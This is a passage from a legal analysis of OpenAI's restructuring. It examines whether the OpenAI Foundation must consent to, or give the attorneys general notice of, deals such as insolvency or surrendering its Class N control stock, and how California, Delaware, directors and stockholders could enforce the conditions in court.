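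Microsoft may need even less from OpenAI Group now. Fortune (2025) reported that the October 2025 agreement gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. If Microsoft already had the technology it wanted, it could hire the researchers without an agreement with OpenAI Group, so the Foundation would have no agreement to veto.

### Hypothetical 8: insolvency or a lender's seizure of assets

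Suppose OpenAI Group borrows $50 billion against its data centres and models and can't repay. This is conceivable for a business projected to burn $115 billion in cash through 2029, a figure Obsolete gave in October 2025.

Borrowing isn't among the six actions that need the Foundation's consent, and offering assets as security isn't the same as selling them. After a default, the lender could take the assets and sell them itself, and paragraph 7 restricts only OpenAI Group. The Foundation's best argument would be that OpenAI Group needed approval before signing the loan. OpenAI Group can't enter an agreement "providing for" a sale of material assets without approval, and a loan contract that lets the lender sell the company's models does, in a sense, provide for their sale. This reading stretches the words, but it has some chance of succeeding.

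OpenAI Group could also file for bankruptcy without triggering any of the six vetoes as written. It could then ask the court for permission to sell assets, and it's unclear how much weight the court would give to the Foundation's veto. If the company couldn't pay its creditors in full, the court could approve a reorganisation plan that cancelled all existing stock, including Class N. The Foundation would then lose control without consenting to anything, so paragraph 19 probably wouldn't require notice. Paragraph 19 would apply much more clearly if the Foundation had negotiated and agreed to the plan beforehand.

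### Hypothetical 9: the Foundation gives up its Class N stock

Suppose the Foundation's board votes to surrender its Class N stock to OpenAI Group, which cancels it. The Foundation keeps its 26% of the ordinary shares. Under Delaware's default rule of one vote per share, the ordinary stockholders would then elect the directors, unless the certificate provided otherwise. If shareholdings were the same as at the closing, Microsoft would have the most votes, with the Foundation just behind.

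Under the MOU, the Foundation could give up the stock without anyone's consent, because paragraph 2 leaves that decision, "if ever", to its board. The clause can be read as a way out for the Foundation, but it also keeps the other stockholders from forcing the Foundation out by having the stock expire. Companies often arrange for special voting stock to expire after some years or when the holder's stake gets too small. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the people who guard the company's mission, through what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". OpenAI's investors can't do this, so they would have to persuade the Foundation to leave.

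Whether the attorneys general would get notice depends partly on how the Foundation gave up control. If OpenAI Group amended its certificate to abolish the Foundation's appointment right, paragraph 19 would plainly apply. A sale of the Class N stock to someone who would then appoint the directors would almost certainly be a change of control. But the provision that Fried and Reiter cite gives the Foundation the voting majority only while the Foundation owns a Class N share, so a buyer might also need an amendment to get that majority. It is harder to tell whether notice would be required if the Foundation simply surrendered control, with no buyer and no amendment.

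### Whether a bare surrender requires notice

The Foundation's lawyers could make a respectable case that giving up the Class N stock doesn't require notice. Paragraph 19 lists the events that do, and this isn't one of them. The paragraph mentions Class N shares only in connection with charter amendments. The drafters can hardly have forgotten the possibility, because they wrote about it in paragraph 2.

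The lawyers could add that consent means agreeing to someone else's proposal, and a surrender would be the Foundation's own act. A surrender also wouldn't necessarily put anyone else in control. Microsoft holds 27% and everyone else holds less, so it might leave no one in control, which isn't quite the same as transferring control.

The case for notice starts with paragraph 2, which says that the Foundation will retain control "so long as" it holds the Class N stock. Losing the stock would therefore end that control, which is most naturally read as a change of control, whoever ends up with the votes.

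The word "consenting" also doesn't necessarily exclude a surrender by the Foundation of its own stock. Paragraph 19 requires notice before the Foundation consents to moving "the headquarters of the NFP or PBC" out of California. The NFP is the Foundation, so the parties used "consenting" for at least one decision that the Foundation makes about itself.

A narrow reading would also produce strange results. The Foundation would have to give three weeks' notice before accepting a material reduction in its Class N rights, but could give up all of them without notice. OpenAI Group could then sign a merger agreement or change its mission the next day without the Foundation's consent, because the vetoes last only as long as the Foundation holds the stock. The rest of the notice clause would have little left to apply to. Courts generally try to avoid reading an agreement in a way that lets one party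 so easily deprive it of effect.

The duty's scope depends on the wording the parties signed, but outside readers have mostly assumed that it is broad. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain described it as covering "any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights" over OpenAI Group, and Obsolete gave a similar account.

The argument that notice is required is stronger, and a court would probably accept it, but this is much less certain than it should be for the most important decision. A cautious Foundation would give notice anyway, but a board that wanted to avoid scrutiny could argue that it didn't have to. The attorneys general might then learn of the surrender only after OpenAI Group had cancelled the stock.

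### What the directors' duties would still require

Even if the directors are allowed to decide on a surrender, their duty to further the mission still applies, whether or not paragraph 19 does. In the California MOU, Attorney General Bonta also reserved all his rights, and the parties agreed that its terms wouldn't determine their rights in any other transaction. It would therefore be hard to argue that Bonta approved a future surrender in advance by agreeing to paragraph 2.

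In April 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public. If that is right, the directors could almost never justify giving it up.

That goes a little too far, because the mission might conceivably be better served without control. Fried and Reiter argue that people with the power to override investors can harm both the investors and their own cause. Their main example at OpenAI is the failed attempt to fire Altman, after which researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left. Obsolete once sketched a plan in which the charity would leave the company with $150 billion and lobby for binding safeguards on advanced AI. A board could consider such a plan in good faith if it believed it could do more good from outside.

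The evidence for it is thin, though. Fried and Reiter's only examples of fully protected guardians are OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. The Foundation can also keep its power and choose not to use it, or appoint more cautious directors. To justify giving up that power, its board would have to explain why the mission needed a permanent loss of control.

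Investors might refuse to rescue OpenAI Group from bankruptcy unless the Foundation gave up its Class N stock. Control of an insolvent company might be worth very little, so giving up the stock could be the better choice, though not automatically. During the 2023 crisis, one director replied to a warning about the company's survival by saying that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The Foundation's directors would have to consider what would happen to the models and researchers in a bankruptcy, and whether humanity would be safer with both under the new investors.

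They would also have to ask for a price, because the right to choose OpenAI's directors is valuable property that the charity can't give away for private profit. Obsolete reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who opposed the restructuring, thought control alone should have entitled the charity to 20–40% of the new company. That stake would have been worth $100–200 billion at closing, several times Public Citizen's 2024 estimate of at least $30 billion. Nobody can know which figure is closer without a real valuation.

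If the Foundation gave up control for free, most of this value would go to private investors. Suppose OpenAI Group's shares rose in total value by $100 billion as a result. The Foundation's 26% stake would gain $26 billion, and the other stockholders would gain $74 billion without paying the charity anything.

A high price wouldn't be enough to justify selling control either. Fried and Reiter contrast OpenAI with the Hershey Company, a chocolate maker controlled by a trust that supports a school. The trustees' job is to produce money for the school, so a good enough offer for control could serve their purpose directly. The Foundation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so its directors would have to explain how the money could do more for that purpose than the control they were selling.

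Most of those directors would have a conflict of interest, since all but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board at closing and they might be deciding whether to free themselves from the charity's supervision. A sound process would probably include separate lawyers for the Foundation, an independent valuation, and a leading role for the directors who serve only the charity. The MOU doesn't list these steps for a surrender, but a board that skipped them would struggle to show that it had acted with loyalty and care.

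The Foundation would also remain bound by promises that it could no longer make OpenAI Group keep. It told California that the company's mission would be identical to its own and that safety decisions would depend only on that mission. Without the Class N stock, it couldn't veto a charter amendment that broke either promise. The contracts for the Safety and Security Committee's approval right and for the company's support of the Foundation have no stated link to Class N, so they could continue, but the Foundation would be relying on a company whose board it had not chosen to carry them out.

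### Results and gaps

| Hypothetical deal | Must the Foundation consent? | Must the attorneys general get 21 days' notice? | How sure is the answer? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Another company acquires OpenAI Group | Yes | Yes | Very sure | The attorneys general can't veto it under the MOU |
| 2. Sale of a large business unit | Yes, if material | Probably not | Fairly sure for a division; less so for the whole business | No threshold for "material"; large sales may need no notice |
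| 3. Tender offer for most ordinary shares | No | Probably not | Sure on consent; fairly sure on notice | "Change of control" has no definition |
| 4. Dilutive funding rounds | Only for certain voting stock or charter changes | Usually not | Sure for shares with no vote on directors | Investors could get vetoes by contract |
| 5. Foundation sells its 26% and keeps Class N | Its own decision | No | Very sure | Charity could sell or give away most of its wealth without this notice |
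| 6. Public listing | Not for the listing itself; probably for some preparations | Only if it changes control, the mission or Class N rights | Fairly sure | A new parent company might fall outside the existing promises |
| 7. Non-exclusive licence and mass hiring | Probably not, unless the safety committee's approval right applies | Probably not | Moderately sure | The business could lose its staff while the Foundation keeps its votes |
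| 8. Insolvency or seizure | Not clearly | Probably not, unless the Foundation agrees to a plan | Unsure | A court could cancel the Class N stock |
| 9. Foundation gives up Class N | Its own decision | Probably yes | Sure on consent; unsure on notice for a bare surrender | Paragraph 19 doesn't name it |

The parties could easily close some of these gaps by adding the surrender of Class N stock and any sale of material assets to paragraph 19, and by defining a change of control. But Bonta presumably couldn't make these changes without OpenAI's agreement, since ending the MOU requires both parties' written consent.

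Better drafting would help much less with a mass hiring. LexBlog points out that safeguards of this kind don't reach commercial pressure that "never triggers a formal checkpoint". If OpenAI's researchers resigned one at a time to join Microsoft, the Foundation would still appoint all of OpenAI's directors, but it would never receive a document to approve.

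## How the attorneys general could enforce the conditions

If the Foundation broke one of its promises, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would have to ask a judge for an order, because the MOU doesn't let him fine OpenAI or cancel a deal. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, would also have to go to court. Bonta could sue on the MOU itself or under charity law. Jennings would depend much more on charity law, because her Statement of No Objection probably isn't a contract.

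### California's MOU as a contract

A California court would very probably treat the memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General and OpenAI as a binding contract, although some memoranda only record what the parties hope to do. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the list of commitments. In paragraph 26, the signatories confirmed that they could bind their side, and in paragraph 24, both parties accepted the San Francisco Superior Court as the venue for disputes. Each side also gave something, since OpenAI made its commitments and the Attorney General promised not to object to the recapitalization.

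The parties named a court but no governing law. A court would almost certainly interpret the contract under California law, since the contract concerns a charity's work and assets in that state.

The conditions also set no penalty for a breach and no deadline for repairing one. A court can award damages for a broken contract, but damages compensate for a loss, and it is hard to put a dollar figure on what Californians lose if OpenAI Group publishes its annual report six months late. Bonta would do better to ask a judge to order the Foundation to keep its promises, for example by handing over missing documents or withholding its consent to a merger until it had given 21 days' notice. Courts make such orders only when a promise is definite enough to enforce, which the notice period easily is, but the promise of "robust" governance guidelines probably isn't.

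Regulators often ask for a settlement that a judge enters as a court order, which is stronger than the MOU. A company that breaks such an order is in contempt of court, and the judge can punish it immediately. A breach of the MOU only lets Bonta sue, and OpenAI could be held in contempt only if it then disobeyed the resulting court order.

The reliance clauses give Bonta a different remedy. Under paragraphs 22 and 28, his promise not to object rested on information that OpenAI asserted was "true and accurate in all material respects". If he learned that OpenAI had hidden a side agreement on voting rights in October 2025, he could argue that his promise no longer held and challenge the recapitalization itself. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI broke a promise in 2028 that it had made honestly in 2025, because the breach wouldn't show that the original information was false.

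He could also use his other powers alongside the contract, because he reserved all his rights in paragraph 28. OpenAI can't end the MOU on its own. The MOU has no expiry date, and paragraph 27 requires both parties' written consent to terminate it.

### Getting an order that reaches OpenAI Group

The only parties to the MOU are the attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the charity. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for Bonta. Renny Hwang, who signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company beneath the charity that the charity was supposed to supervise. This looks bad but probably has no legal effect, because Hwang confirmed his authority in the document and the Foundation relied on the MOU when it went ahead with the recapitalization the next day. His signature also didn't make OpenAI OpCo a party.

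OpenAI Group didn't sign, and could hardly have done so on 27 October, because Delaware didn't approve its certificate of incorporation until the 28th. Yet many of the terms describe what OpenAI Group will do, such as publish reports and make its executives available for meetings.

Bonta could argue that the company is bound anyway, because the parties defined "OpenAI" as the charity "together with its subsidiaries" and "OpenAI" makes some of the promises. The company would have the stronger argument that under paragraph 23 the terms apply only to the parties, and that a parent doesn't normally bind a subsidiary by signing for itself.

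Enforcing the conditions through the Foundation would be simpler, because it promised that OpenAI Group would do certain things and is in breach if the company doesn't do them. A court could order the Foundation to use its powers, for example to replace the company's directors or refuse consent to a deal. California courts can also enforce an injunction against people who know about it and help the named party break it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have difficulty denying that they knew about an injunction against the Foundation.

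Some of the terms, including the mission-only rule and the Foundation's vetoes, are in OpenAI Group's certificate, so they bind the company whether or not it signed anything. But the vetoes belong to the Foundation, so if OpenAI Group ignored one, the Foundation would be the natural plaintiff, not an attorney general. The Foundation's directors would then have to sue a company that most of them help to run. If they refused, an attorney general could sue them for failing to protect the charity's property. That would probably work, but the extra lawsuit would take time when days might matter.

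### What Delaware's statement is

Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on her own authority. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Tyler Whitmer contrasts it with California's memorandum, which both sides signed. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) uses looser labels, calling the outcome both a settlement and an agreement.

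Jennings's decision is better described as a conditional use of discretion. An attorney general who reviews a charity's plans can sue, do nothing, or announce that she won't sue as long as certain conditions hold. Jennings chose the third option. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that she obtained OpenAI's commitments "as a condition" of issuing her statement. Whitmer adds that Jennings also made her decision conditional on her financial advisers finding the terms fair to the charity.

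If OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings would be free to object to the recapitalization after all. But the recapitalization closed on the day she issued the statement, so objecting would mean asking a court to take apart a company in which thousands of new stockholders have interests. She would be more likely to sue over the breach and use the statement as evidence of what the Foundation's directors knew the mission required.

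Jennings could still try to show that there was a contract. Delaware courts accept a promise not to bring a plausible claim as fair exchange for another promise, and a party can accept an offer by acting on it. She could argue that she offered not to object if OpenAI agreed to her terms, and that OpenAI accepted by closing the deal. If that argument failed, a court can also enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on, though Delaware judges want strong proof that the promise existed. OpenAI signed nearly identical terms in California the day before, which would help prove that it did.

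Whitmer thinks the attorneys general can now sue OpenAI for violating either document. That seems right for California's document but only arguable for Delaware's. The difference matters less because the Foundation is a Delaware charity and Jennings has the clearest authority over how its directors behave.

### Powers that existed before October 2025

Both attorneys general already had the power to investigate the Foundation and sue its directors before either document existed. According to Not For Private Gain, the conditions add a second kind of violation, because an office can now check whether OpenAI has done particular things, such as publish a report, as well as whether its directors have met their general duties. Breach of a specific promise is much easier to prove in court than disloyalty.

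Enforcement usually starts with an investigation. Under California's charity-supervision Act, the attorney general can require a charity, its directors or almost anyone who deals with it to produce records and answer questions under oath. Delaware's attorney general can also subpoena witnesses and documents. Both offices served investigative subpoenas on OpenAI in autumn 2026 (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*; Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

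Either office could sue for breach of duty or misuse of charitable assets and seek an injunction against a planned deal. It could also ask the court to make directors repay what the charity lost, or to make whoever received the charity's property return it. California's attorney general has ten years to bring most claims of this type and can recover legal costs from the defendants if the suit succeeds. California's attorney general can also suspend a charity's registration, without which the charity may not lawfully operate or raise money in the state.

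Removing directors is harder. A California statute lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's directors for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, but it is part of the rules for charities formed in California. Delaware's corporation statute also has a removal procedure, but it requires a criminal conviction or an earlier judgment for disloyalty, and the request normally has to come from the corporation or someone suing in its name. Jennings would probably rely instead on the older powers over charities held by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

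The court has used those powers on a large scale at least once. Howard Hughes was the only trustee of a Delaware medical charity that owned Hughes Aircraft, one of the country's biggest defence contractors, and he died in 1976 without leaving anyone in charge of the charity. After Delaware's attorney general sued, the court appointed eight new trustees in 1984, which gave them control of the company. They sold it to General Motors the next year. The case only partly supports removing the Foundation's directors, because the court was filling a vacancy and didn't have to remove anyone.

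Delaware's attorney general can also ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. Against the Foundation, this power is mainly useful as a threat, because revoking the charter would leave it unclear who should hold the Class N stock.

Charity law applies to OpenAI Group only through the Foundation. Laws against deceptive business practices and public nuisances apply to the company directly, whoever controls it. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit alleges both, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

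### How closely a court would examine the directors' decision

If the Foundation's board agreed to a sale and an attorney general sued, the outcome would depend heavily on how much the judge deferred to the board. Delaware's leading case on this is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991. Charles Oberly, then the attorney general, challenged a deal over shares that the Kirby family's foundation held in Alleghany, a company the family led.

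The court had to decide whether to judge the foundation's directors as trustees or as corporate directors. A trustee who deals with the trust for personal benefit is usually in breach even if the price was fair. A corporate director can defend the same deal by showing that it was fair, or that informed colleagues with no stake in it approved it. The court applied the corporate rules because the founders had set up a corporation, and it upheld the deal. It also held that judges shouldn't second-guess a charity board's ordinary decisions any more than a company board's.

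An attorney general who merely thinks a sale of OpenAI Group is unwise would have difficulty blocking it in Delaware. If informed and independent directors concluded that the sale would serve humanity, a judge would not overrule them just because the judge disagreed.

*Oberly* also contains two ideas that would help the state. The first is that courts scrutinize a deal more closely when directors have conflicts of interest. Delaware courts have held since *Weinberger v. UOP* in 1983 that someone who sits on the boards of two companies in the same deal owes full loyalty to both. Most of the Foundation's directors were in that position at closing. Unless the directors who serve only the charity had run the process with their own advisers, the Foundation would probably have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

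Those who run a charity also have a special duty to advance its limited purpose and protect its assets. The court added that an act which plainly threatens that purpose is outside the charity's powers. Not For Private Gain made this argument in April 2025, and an attorney general would surely repeat it against a buyer who had no duty to the mission. But it would be hard to show that the threat is plain. The Foundation's lawyers would present the buyer as careful and offer safety promises and expert testimony. The judge would then have to choose between forecasts about AI, and judges tend to leave that sort of choice to the board.

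### Delaware law in a California court

A San Francisco judge would probably also apply *Oberly*, because of the internal affairs doctrine and because paragraph 5 of the MOU already measures the directors' duties by Delaware law.

California law would still govern the MOU as a contract, the Foundation's registration and reporting, and the attorney general's power to investigate. It is less clear which state's law would govern matters such as deals in which a director has a financial interest, where California's statute for its own charities is stricter than *Oberly*. Bonta might argue that California's protections apply to assets a charity holds in the state, wherever it is incorporated. The Foundation would answer that self-dealing by directors is a core internal affair of the corporation. The Foundation's argument would be easier to make, but courts have rarely had to decide the question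 for a charity of this type.

Jennings wouldn't face this problem. The Court of Chancery would apply Delaware law without dispute, and anyone who becomes a director of a Delaware corporation accepts that the state's courts can hear claims about their conduct as a director, even if they live in San Francisco. If both offices opposed a sale, Delaware might bring the case about directors' duties while California sued over any breach of the MOU.

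### The Hershey Trust, 2002

In one famous case, an attorney general stopped a charity from selling control of a large company. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had put his fortune into a trust for a boarding school in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust owned about 31% of Hershey Foods Corporation and, through a special class of shares, held about 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in that stock.

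The Hershey trust's board decided to diversify by selling the company. When the news came out on 25 July 2002, Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Workers, residents and former pupils opposed the sale because they feared that a buyer would close the local factories. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was running for governor that autumn. In August he asked the county court that supervises charitable trusts to block any sale made without its approval.

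Fisher argued that the ultimate beneficiary of any charity is the public, and that losing the company would do the community serious and permanent harm. No price had been set yet, and he didn't claim that it would be too low. The trustees replied that their duty was to the school's children, for whom diversification was plainly prudent, and that Fisher's own office had earlier encouraged it.

Judge Warren Morgan heard the case on 3 September and granted a preliminary injunction the next day. It barred the trustees from committing to sell control without the court's permission. The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered about $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes together offered about $10.5 billion. On 17 September the board voted 10 to 7 to call off the sale. A divided appeals court upheld the injunction the following day. Ten of the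 board's 17 members left that November, and the legislature passed a law that made a future sale harder.

The timing of Fisher's case is encouraging for an attorney general enforcing the conditions on OpenAI. Fisher went to court before there was a contract, and the judge accepted that a loss of control can be a harm that money won't repair. Fisher also didn't have to win a trial, because a temporary order was enough to make the trustees give up.

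The differences from Hershey are large, though. Hershey's charity was a trust under a court's continuing authority, while the Foundation is a corporation whose directors get deference under *Oberly*. A Pennsylvania ruling also doesn't bind judges in Delaware or California. And Fisher had 41 days between the news and the injunction, nearly twice the notice the Foundation has to give.

An attorney general would have a better case on the merits against the Foundation than Fisher had against the trustees. The trustees only had to earn money for the school, whereas a lawsuit to preserve the Foundation's control would serve the charity's stated beneficiaries and not just the neighbours.

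Two law professors, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, later estimated from movements in Hershey's share price that Fisher's victory cost stockholders about $2.7 billion, including $850 million for the trust. If they are right, an elected official protected voters' jobs at the expense of the children he was supposed to represent. The risk of an attorney general putting voters ahead of a charity's beneficiaries may be greater with OpenAI, because when the beneficiaries are "all of humanity," an attorney general can present almost any motive as the public's interest.

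### From notice to an injunction hearing

If the Foundation gives California complete notice on Monday 3 May 2027 that it plans to consent to a merger in which a large technology company buys OpenAI Group, the Foundation can consent from Monday 24 May.

To stop it, the attorney general would have to ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that a judge can grant on a day's warning. An ordinary motion would take too long. In California's courts, the party making a motion must normally file its papers at least 16 court days before the hearing. Even if the office filed on the day it got the notice, the earliest hearing would be Tuesday 25 May, a day too late.

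| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 3 May | The notice counts as filed, and the office hires a valuation firm at the Foundation's expense |
| Thursday 6 May | The office asks for the draft merger agreement, board minutes and any fairness opinion |
| Friday 14 May | The office tells the Foundation that it objects and asks for a promise to wait; the Foundation refuses |
| Wednesday 19 May | The office sues in San Francisco and warns the Foundation that it will ask for an emergency order the next day |
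| Thursday 20 May | A judge forbids the Foundation to consent for the time being |
| Monday 24 May | The notice period is over, but the judge's order still prevents consent |
| Friday 4 June | Latest date for the injunction hearing, unless the judge finds good reason to allow another week |

The order on 20 May is the most important. The office has had 17 days to prepare, with perhaps a week to read the main documents. It has to persuade the judge that the Foundation might consent within days and that the harm would be hard to reverse, which should be easy enough if a merger agreement is waiting for signature. It doesn't yet need to prove its case.

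The hearing on 4 June would be much harder. California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime. The Foundation gave proper notice in this example, so the office can't claim a breach of paragraph 19. It would have to rely on the directors' duty to further the mission, which is also a promise in paragraph 5. Its best evidence would be about who negotiated for the charity, whether they had their own lawyers, and how they valued control. The Foundation would say that delay could kill a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A private plaintiff would normally have to post a bond against that loss, but the state doesn't.

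If the judge refused the injunction, the Foundation could consent the same day. If she granted it, the buyer would have to wait a year or more for a trial or drop the deal, and many buyers wouldn't wait. The Hershey trustees gave up their sale within two weeks of an injunction.

The office could get a case before a judge within 21 days if it starts work at once and the Foundation answers its questions, but that isn't enough time to establish whether the sale is good for humanity. In practice, the office would get most of its influence from the conversation on 14 May, because a buyer about to commit that much money would rather change the terms than sign a contract that is subject to a lawsuit.

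### After signing and after closing

An attorney general who missed the 21 days could still ask for an injunction at any point before the merger closed. A big merger usually takes months to close, partly because antitrust authorities have to review it. But by then the buyer would have a contract, and OpenAI Group might owe it a large fee if the deal fell through. A judge would count both against the state.

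The conditions would be harder to enforce after a deal closes. Within weeks, the buyer could copy the model weights, merge the research teams and cancel the old shares, and no court order could undo what the buyer had learned. Courts are very reluctant to unwind mergers for this reason and usually award money instead, which is poor compensation for a charity that was supposed to keep control. California's appeal rules are another reason to seek an order before closing. An order that forbids an act normally stays in force during an appeal, but one that requires a party to do something, such as return a company, is normally suspended until the appeal is over.

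It would also matter which condition OpenAI had broken. If OpenAI Group merged without the Foundation's consent, it would have violated its own certificate, and Delaware courts generally treat acts that violate a certificate as void. If the Foundation consented but never told the attorneys general, that failure would violate the MOU and the Delaware statement. A buyer who didn't know about the missing notice could argue that its merger was valid and that the state's claim was against the Foundation. But the MOU is public, and any serious buyer's lawyers would have read it, which would make it harder for the buyer to claim that it had acted in good faith.

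### Whether an attorney general would sue

An attorney general has wide discretion over whether to bring a case, and neither document obliges either office to enforce anything. Jennings said in October 2025 that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intervention in a company's basic structure "does not happen often" and mostly concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

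Jennings's office is small for litigation against OpenAI. Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, led the 2025 talks for the office, and Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis to support him. The Foundation has to pay for experts to review a deal that requires notice, but not for any litigation that might follow.

California has more lawyers but also more to lose if OpenAI leaves. OpenAI told the state in the MOU that it brings in over a billion dollars a year. During the negotiations, its executives reportedly discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta the company wouldn't threaten to leave if Bonta sued. Paragraph 1 makes leaving harder, but an attorney general would still think about the jobs, as Fisher did.

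### New attorneys general

Voters in both states elected attorneys general on 3 November 2026 to four-year terms that begin in January 2027. California allows only two terms, so Bonta must leave office by January 2031. The conditions have no end date, and the Foundation's warrant runs until 2040. Whoever is in office when a buyer appears may have had no part in the 2025 negotiations.

The MOU remains in force after Bonta leaves office because he entered into it on behalf of the people of California. His successors can enforce it and are bound by its terms, as he is. They could also agree to end it, which under paragraph 27 requires only the written consent of both parties. They wouldn't need a judge's approval, a public hearing, a stated reason, Delaware's agreement or an advance announcement. A successor who wanted less conflict with OpenAI could end the notice duty with a short letter countersigned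 by the Foundation.

Such a letter wouldn't change the Foundation's vetoes or the mission-only rule in OpenAI Group's certificate, the directors' duties under Delaware law, or Delaware's notice requirement. A later attorney general could still sue under the charity-supervision Act. But the letter would end the promises that exist only in the MOU, such as the quarterly meetings with California and the notice of a move out of the state, and OpenAI would have no reason to offer them again.

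In Delaware, a successor could let the commitments lapse even more quietly, because there is no contract to terminate. She could tell the Foundation that she no longer expected a particular commitment to be kept, or just not react when OpenAI broke it. A tougher successor could enforce the existing commitments more strictly, but she would need OpenAI's agreement or a court order to add new ones.

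## Who else could go to court

If both attorneys general chose not to enforce a condition, only a few other people could take OpenAI to court. Most would have to sue over something related, such as a gift or a shareholding, rather than the condition itself.

### The Foundation

The Foundation has the strongest claims because it holds the Class N rights in OpenAI Group's certificate. Delaware courts treat a certificate as a contract between a company and its stockholders. If OpenAI Group signed a merger agreement without the Foundation's written approval, the Foundation could ask the Court of Chancery to stop the merger. If the company's board refused to seat a director the Foundation had appointed, the Foundation could use a fast-track procedure to have the court decide who the rightful directors are. The Foundation could also sue on its contracts with the company, which cover the safety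 committee's approval right and access to research and staff.

But the Foundation's board would have to vote for the lawsuit, and the overlap between the two boards makes that unlikely. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that the two directors who had joined since the recapitalization, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also sat on both boards. It also called for OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. If the board doesn't, the directors would have to get advice on suing OpenAI Group from lawyers who may also work for the company.

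A Foundation board majority willing to sue could usually replace the company's directors instead, which would be easier because it wouldn't require a judge. A lawsuit makes most sense when the Foundation can't use that power effectively, for example because hostile stockholders dispute its appointments.

### A Foundation director who disagrees

Suppose the Foundation's board votes to give up its Class N stock, and Zico Kolter, who has no seat on the company's board, votes against it. He could probably sue in California to stop the Foundation's board.

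Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court let a minority of a charitable medical college's trustees sue as well. The majority wanted to turn the college from a school of osteopathy into one of conventional medicine, and the minority thought this would betray the purpose for which the college held its property.

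Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, explained the court's reasoning in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Relying on the attorney general alone had practical problems, and the court saw no reason why others shouldn't supplement that power. It wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but it was mainly worried about suits by the general public rather than by trustees, who are few and already responsible for managing the charity's affairs.

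California later codified this right in section 5142 of its Corporations Code, which lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of charitable trust. They must notify the attorney general, who can join the case. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a director who sues and then loses her seat can continue the case. So if section 5142 applied and Kolter sued, the Foundation's majority couldn't end his lawsuit by voting him off the board.

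The Foundation would answer that the internal affairs doctrine requires Delaware law, but Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument when OpenAI made it against Musk. She reasoned that the doctrine doesn't apply when another state has a closer connection to the dispute, and that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and allegedly breached its duties there. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a dispute among directors is more of an internal affair than a dispute with a donor, but the ruling does concern the same charity.

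Delaware seems less open to suits by directors. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), its Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on a company's behalf, partly because the stockholders already could. That reasoning applies poorly to the Foundation, which is a charity and has no stockholders, but a Delaware judge might respond that the attorney general can sue instead.

Kolter might do better by suing as a member of the charity. In Delaware, members of a corporation without stock can generally sue on its behalf, as stockholders can in an ordinary company. OpenAI's first bylaws made the directors its only members. If the current bylaws still do, a dissenting director could sue in Delaware after all, though he would probably have to remain a member until the case ended.

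A director might also be able to seek a colleague's removal. In an April brief in Musk's case, OpenAI (2026) argued that Musk couldn't demand Altman's removal because, under California law, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. OpenAI didn't concede that a court could apply the statute to a Delaware charity if one of them asked, but the brief would make it a little awkward for OpenAI to argue that a court couldn't.

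### Stockholders of OpenAI Group

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

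If every share is worth the same, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation and about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft and the Foundation each own far more. Employees could try to pool their shares, but they would need many colleagues willing to sue their employer.

A stock market listing would lower the threshold for OpenAI Group to $2 million of stock, because that is less than 2% of any company worth more than $100 million. At a valuation of $852 billion, $2 million is about 0.0002% of the company, and a moderately rich critic could buy that much quickly.

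But a critic who bought shares in order to sue over an earlier decision would usually be too late. These lawsuits are usually derivative, which means the stockholder sues on the company's behalf over harm to the company. A derivative plaintiff must have owned shares when the directors made the decision. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to bring the case, or show why asking would be pointless.

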